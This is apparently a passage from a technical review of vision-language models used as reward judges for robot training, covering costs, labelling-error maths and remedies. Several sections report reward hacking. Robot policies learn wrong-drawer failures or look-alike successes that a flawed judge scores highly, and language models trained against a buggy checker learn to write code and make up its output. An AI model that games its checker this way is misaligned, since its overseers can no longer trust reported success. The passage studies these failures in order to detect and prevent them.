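Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for paying for a closed model. They trained agents on four simulated tasks and changed only the model that judged success. On all four, agents trained with GPT-5.5 or the older GPT-4.1 did much better than those trained with Cosmos-Reason2-8B, an open NVIDIA model. GPT-4.1 came close to GPT-5.5 on opening and closing a tap but was less reliable on assembling parts and sliding a plate. Their method limits cost and delay by sending the closed model only selected observations. The comparison doesn't include an open model trained specifically to give rewards, such as Robometer.

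Open models with special training have done better against closed models without it. Liang and colleagues tested how well several models detected failures among 100 real robot attempts. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most failures and raises few false alarms. Robometer averaged 0.81, RoboReward-4B 0.74 and GPT-5 mini 0.33. However, GPT-5 mini is a small 2025 model and far from the frontier.

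*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) reports a similar gap for a stronger model. Given a pair of images and a description of the task, Gemini 3 averaged 0.55 on the paper's tests of small differences in progress. Versions of the paper's critic trained only on successful attempts averaged 0.87 to 0.89. Adding failed attempts to the training data improved the critic further.

Prompting can change the ranking again. Memmel and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra describe each video before judging it, and it beat models trained on robot data. Their tests measured the quality of the judgments, but describing every video takes many output tokens. That may be worth the money for one judgment per episode, but it would be slow and expensive for one every 10 steps.

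A newer closed model also isn't guaranteed to produce a better agent. *CoRe* (2026) tested two existing ways of learning a reward on a simulated hammering task, first with older models and then with newer ones.

| Method | Change of model | Change in success rate | Change in API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRM | GPT-4.1 mini → GPT-5.4 | 54.0% → 54.7% | $0.06 → $0.53 |
| RRM | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3% → 62.6% | $0.31 → $1.88 |
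| CoRe | None (uses both older models) | 97.3% | $0.37 |

In the paper, FRM and RRM are methods that learn a single form of reward, and CoRe combines different forms. On one task, GPT-5.4 cost nine times as much as GPT-4.1 mini and made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash cost six times as much as its predecessor and helped more than GPT-5.4 did. Combining rewards from the two older models helped far more than either upgrade. All of these models are closed, but the result also matters for anyone considering an open one, because a weak agent may need a different reward method instead of a stronger judge.

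A small trial can help show whether a smaller open model could replace the frontier model for a particular task. Having a reasoning frontier model compare 500 pairs of images costs about $13, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B can label the same pairs in about two minutes on an RTX 3090. Checking 100 of the pairs by hand would show whether the open model is usually right and whether its mistakes are concentrated in one kind of image.

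## How labelling errors affect the trained agent

More accurate labels don't always train a better agent, as Phi-3.5's sheep-shearing results showed. Accuracy measures how often labels are wrong, but not whether the errors are random or all in the same direction.

### Random errors cost extra labels

Suppose image B is closer to the goal than image A, and the VLM compares them n times. Each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Count +1 for a label that favours B and −1 for one that favours A. The average vote is

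(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

so after n labels B leads by about n(1 − 2e) votes. Chance moves that total up or down by about √n. For the lead to be z times the chance variation,

n(1 − 2e) = z√n, which gives n = z² / (1 − 2e)²

With enough labels for the same pair, the majority will favour the better image as long as the error rate e is below one half, but the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². Random errors cancel in much the same way when a reward network trains on many similar pairs.

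| Label accuracy | 1 − 2e | Labels needed, relative to a perfect labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 82% | 0.64 | 2.4 |
| 67% | 0.34 | 8.7 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 100 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Phi-3.5 averaged 82% and 67% accuracy in the tests by Chen and colleagues. By this formula, the weaker labeller needs about 3.5 times as many labels, so it saves money only if each label costs less than about 28% as much. The formula ignores the fact that more accurate votes also vary less, which raises the ratio to about 5.3 for repeated votes on a single pair.

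Price gaps between models in late 2026 are far wider than either ratio. If a frontier model were 82% accurate and a cheap-tier model 67%, 10,000 reasoned comparisons from the frontier model would cost about $270, while 35,000 from the cheap-tier model would cost about $12. Since a cheap-tier label costs an eightieth as much, the cheap model is the better buy under the formula at any accuracy above about 54%. However, the formula is not a sound basis for buying labels, because a VLM's errors are seldom purely random.

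Abstentions fit into the same calculation. If the labeller abstains on a share *a* of the pairs, the cost of a given amount of evidence is proportional to

price per query / [(1 − a)(1 − 2e)²]

In the SPEAR tests by Wu and colleagues, one query about drawer images more than 30 frames apart was worth about 44 queries about images at most five frames apart.

Experiments with language models support the idea that random errors mostly cause delay. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on arithmetic and built errors into the program that checked their answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. They also describe earlier theoretical work showing that learning with random errors can succeed if the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. When the checker misjudges correct and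 wrong answers with the same probability e, the difference between those two acceptance rates is 1 − 2e, the same quantity as in the derivation.

### Errors that repeat

More labels don't help when the VLM makes the same mistake every time. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm place a cube in a tray and asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B whether the arm had succeeded. In some failures, the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor. When the cube was above the tray's rim, the model labelled none of 160 images a success. When the cube was lower, the rim hid the gap beneath it from the low front camera, and the model labelled 148 of 160 images a success.

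Guan and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of errors matters when the number of errors stays the same. In each round, a scripted controller made 100 attempts with varied settings, such as where and how high to release the cube. The program fitted the next round's settings to the attempts that the judge accepted. In a second version, the program shuffled the judge's verdicts among the attempts that had actually succeeded and, separately, among those that had actually failed. Shuffling kept the number of each kind of error in the round the same but broke the link between errors and particular situations.

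When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL judged attempts from the low front camera, final success was 75.8% with the real verdicts and 92.8% with the shuffled ones. Most of the gap came from attempts that left the cube on the table behind the tray, which made up 15.4% of final attempts with the real verdicts and 1.2% with the shuffled ones. The effect was clear in only four of the eight combinations of judge, task and camera, and the controller was much simpler than a neural policy.

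In one of those combinations, the controller trained with the judge that was more accurate overall performed worse. On average across all tasks and cameras, Qwen3.8-27B accepted about 10% of failures as successes, and the smaller Qwen3-VL accepted about 21%. But on the tray task with an angled camera, the controller trained on the larger model's verdicts succeeded 83.4% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the controller trained on the smaller model's. The larger model's mistakes were concentrated in fewer kinds of failure.

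Favouring the second image is another repeated error, and the harm it does depends on how the images are ordered. Wu and colleagues noticed this bias when they tried RL-VLM-F's prompt, and largely removed it by having the model describe each candidate separately first. Suppose a model picks the second image on 60% of pairs whatever the images show, and answers the rest correctly. If the program orders each pair at random, which adds no cost, the bias acts like random noise and the labels are 70% accurate. If the newer image always comes second, the model labels every advance correctly but also labels 60% of retreats as advances. With rewards of +1 and −1, closing the drawer then earns 0.2 per comparison on average.

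### False positives and false negatives

Even a few false positives (failures accepted as successes) can mislead a policy. Suppose 100 attempts at opening a drawer include 10 successes, 5 failures that look successful because the arm hides the closed drawer, and 85 clear failures. The judge accepts 8 of the successes, all 5 look-alikes and none of the clear failures, so it is 93% accurate. In each round, the policy learns to reproduce the accepted attempts in proportion to how often they occurred.

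| Round | Real successes | Look-alikes | Success rate according to the judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 13% | 93% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 88% | 49% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% | 90% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% | 96% | 14% |

The judge accepts look-alikes slightly more often than real successes, so the share of look-alikes grows in every round. Real success rises sharply at first, so anyone who stopped checking after round 1 would miss the problem. If the judge instead rejected every look-alike and accepted only one real success in ten, the policy would still learn from real successes, but it would need about eight times as many episodes to collect the same number of them.

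In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early case that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They trained agents on three games with rewards from embedding models. On average, these agents scored 41–49% below agents rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar situations, and did worse than agents given no extra reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to fetch a key, the embedding model rewarded it even for falling off cliffs.

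Huang and colleagues tested false negatives and false positives separately, by removing some correct rewards in one test and adding small one-time rewards at wrong locations in another. The added rewards lowered scores more. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because there were only a few correct rewards to remove, so removing a given percentage of them introduced far fewer errors than adding rewards to the same percentage of the whole map. They also acknowledge that their tasks, which were long and had very sparse rewards, may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

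Egashira and colleagues provide more controlled evidence, though from arithmetic instead of images:

| Error built into the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Delay, then nearly normal performance |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct one | Performance levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Performance levels off too low |
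| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Performance collapses to near zero |

The models avoided the format that the checker rejected and kept learning. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward after about 50 training steps, so the rewards provided little signal for further improvement. With "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output. Complete collapse was possible even when false positives were very rare at the start, so an error rate measured before training couldn't predict the outcome.

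Requiring more confidence before accepting an attempt can reduce false positives. *VLAW* (2026) reduced them substantially by counting an attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. But a threshold that is too strict can reject enough real successes to make the trained controller worse. In one of Guan and colleagues' stacking tests, a threshold of 0.995 kept only about a third of real successes and lowered the controller's final success rate from 91.4% to 72.8%. In three other settings, a stricter threshold raised the final success rate by about 11 points.

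### Training against a flawed judge

Training makes any behaviour that earns a high reward more common, including behaviour that the judge rewards by mistake. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer or RoboReward. Each training run lasted 5,040 episodes.

| Reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer further |
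|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's true outcome | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. It still passed an ordinary accuracy test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise. Judged by the success rate alone, training with Robometer also appeared to be going well.

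The results were similar on a real robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% when the reward came from Robometer, but only to 10.0% when it came from the simulator's true outcome.

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy then satisfies

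new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt gets its group's average score and β = 0.5, the formula raises the share of successes from 17% to 30% and the share of wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Both shares grow because both groups score above the overall average.

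A smaller β strengthens optimisation, so the highest-scoring attempts come to dominate whether or not they succeed. In two runs with a simpler policy, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and true success fell. Gentler training delayed the problem but did not prevent it. With Robometer, wrong-drawer failures kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point.

A fixed judge can also come to miss a larger share of failures even when its verdicts aren't used for training. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues selected training attempts by the simulator's true outcome and only recorded the judge's verdicts. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. But when an attempt left the cube hanging in the gripper, the judge wrongly accepted it 50.0% of the time, up from 31.1% before training, because training had removed a larger share of the failures the judge caught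 than of those it missed. The wrongly accepted attempts still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, so the policy was safer to use even though its remaining failures were harder to detect.

### The errors each saving invites

| Saving | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Reusing an answer for several steps | Stale labels keep rewarding the agent after it has undone its progress |
| One judgment per episode | False positives outnumber real successes early in training |
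| A learned reward model | Unfamiliar images get unreliable scores |
| Labelling only easy pairs | Nearly finished and finished states get almost the same score |
| A smaller VLM | The judge misses small gaps or accepts the wrong object |

When the judge gives one judgment per episode, the harm from wrong labels depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose the policy completes the task in 1 of 625 episodes, as in the earlier drawer example, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of failures. The judge accepts about 31 failures for every real success. If those errors are random, they mainly slow learning, because they don't reward any particular behaviour. If they all come from one kind of failure, the agent is rewarded for that failure much more often than for completing the task. For a policy that succeeds 41% of the time, only about 7% of accepted episodes would be failures.

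Methods for reducing cost or latency can also work badly together. A small VLM may miss a two-centimetre gap, and a selection rule that avoids hard pairs would then prevent the program from ever querying a better model about it.

### Which remedies help

New VLM labels collected during training can correct a learned reward model's scores for unfamiliar images, but not the VLM's own mistakes. In the CriticHack experiments, the reward model scored every new attempt directly, so no score was out of date, but the policy still learned to open the wrong drawer.

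Ensembles, which average several models, have a similar limit. Chen and colleagues average three Siamese networks, which evens out differences between them, but all three train on labels from the same VLM and can all learn its mistakes. Using different VLMs helps only if they make different mistakes. Three VLMs that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach about 90% by majority vote. Combining Robometer and RoboReward would not have corrected the errors on the drawer task, because both scored wrong-drawer failures well above their average.

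Noise-robust losses, such as the one used in ERL-VLM, reduce the influence of isolated wrong labels. The ERL-VLM paper, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, also tests label smoothing, which trains the network as if a fixed share of labels were wrong at random. Label smoothing didn't help, probably because that share couldn't be estimated. Neither method can detect an error that appears consistently in the labels.

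Spot checks by a stronger model can expose consistent errors, provided the program chooses some of them at random. ROVED, the method of Ghosh and colleagues, sends a pair to the expensive labeller when the cheap label and the reward network disagree, so a mistake they share can escape the check. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how misleading a system's own checks can be by having language models solve maths problems and a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, check the answers. The error rate according to GPT-4o mini stayed near 3% throughout training, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

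On harder problems, the cheap checker accepted 42% of wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted 5–9%. GPT-4.1 also rejected many correct answers, since it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

For robots, rechecking only the attempts the judge accepts limits the cost and targets false positives. If the judge accepts half of the 2,000 episodes in the example run, rechecking them with a reasoning frontier model costs about $24, using a single image for each. But even a stronger model can't detect a gap that the camera doesn't show. Guan and colleagues gave the same judge a second camera view whenever it accepted an attempt from the first. This raised success from 75.6% to 94.0% in the setting where the judge's errors had done the most harm, and final success was at least 93.8% in all eight settings.

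In a simulator, a program can also remove the misleading part of the image. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the new frames. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with rewards based on the true outcome. In a cube-stacking task where ordinary Robometer rewards had raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%, the new scores eliminated them.

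A real robot can't reset the scene this way, but its operators can look for the problem before training. Luo and colleagues recommend running the starting policy 120 to 512 times, labelling the outcomes by hand and comparing the average score for each type of outcome. If a type of failure scores above the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. On the drawer task, the failure could replace any other attempt. In stacking, the policy chose between two cubes, so the failure had to be compared with correct stacks. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training.
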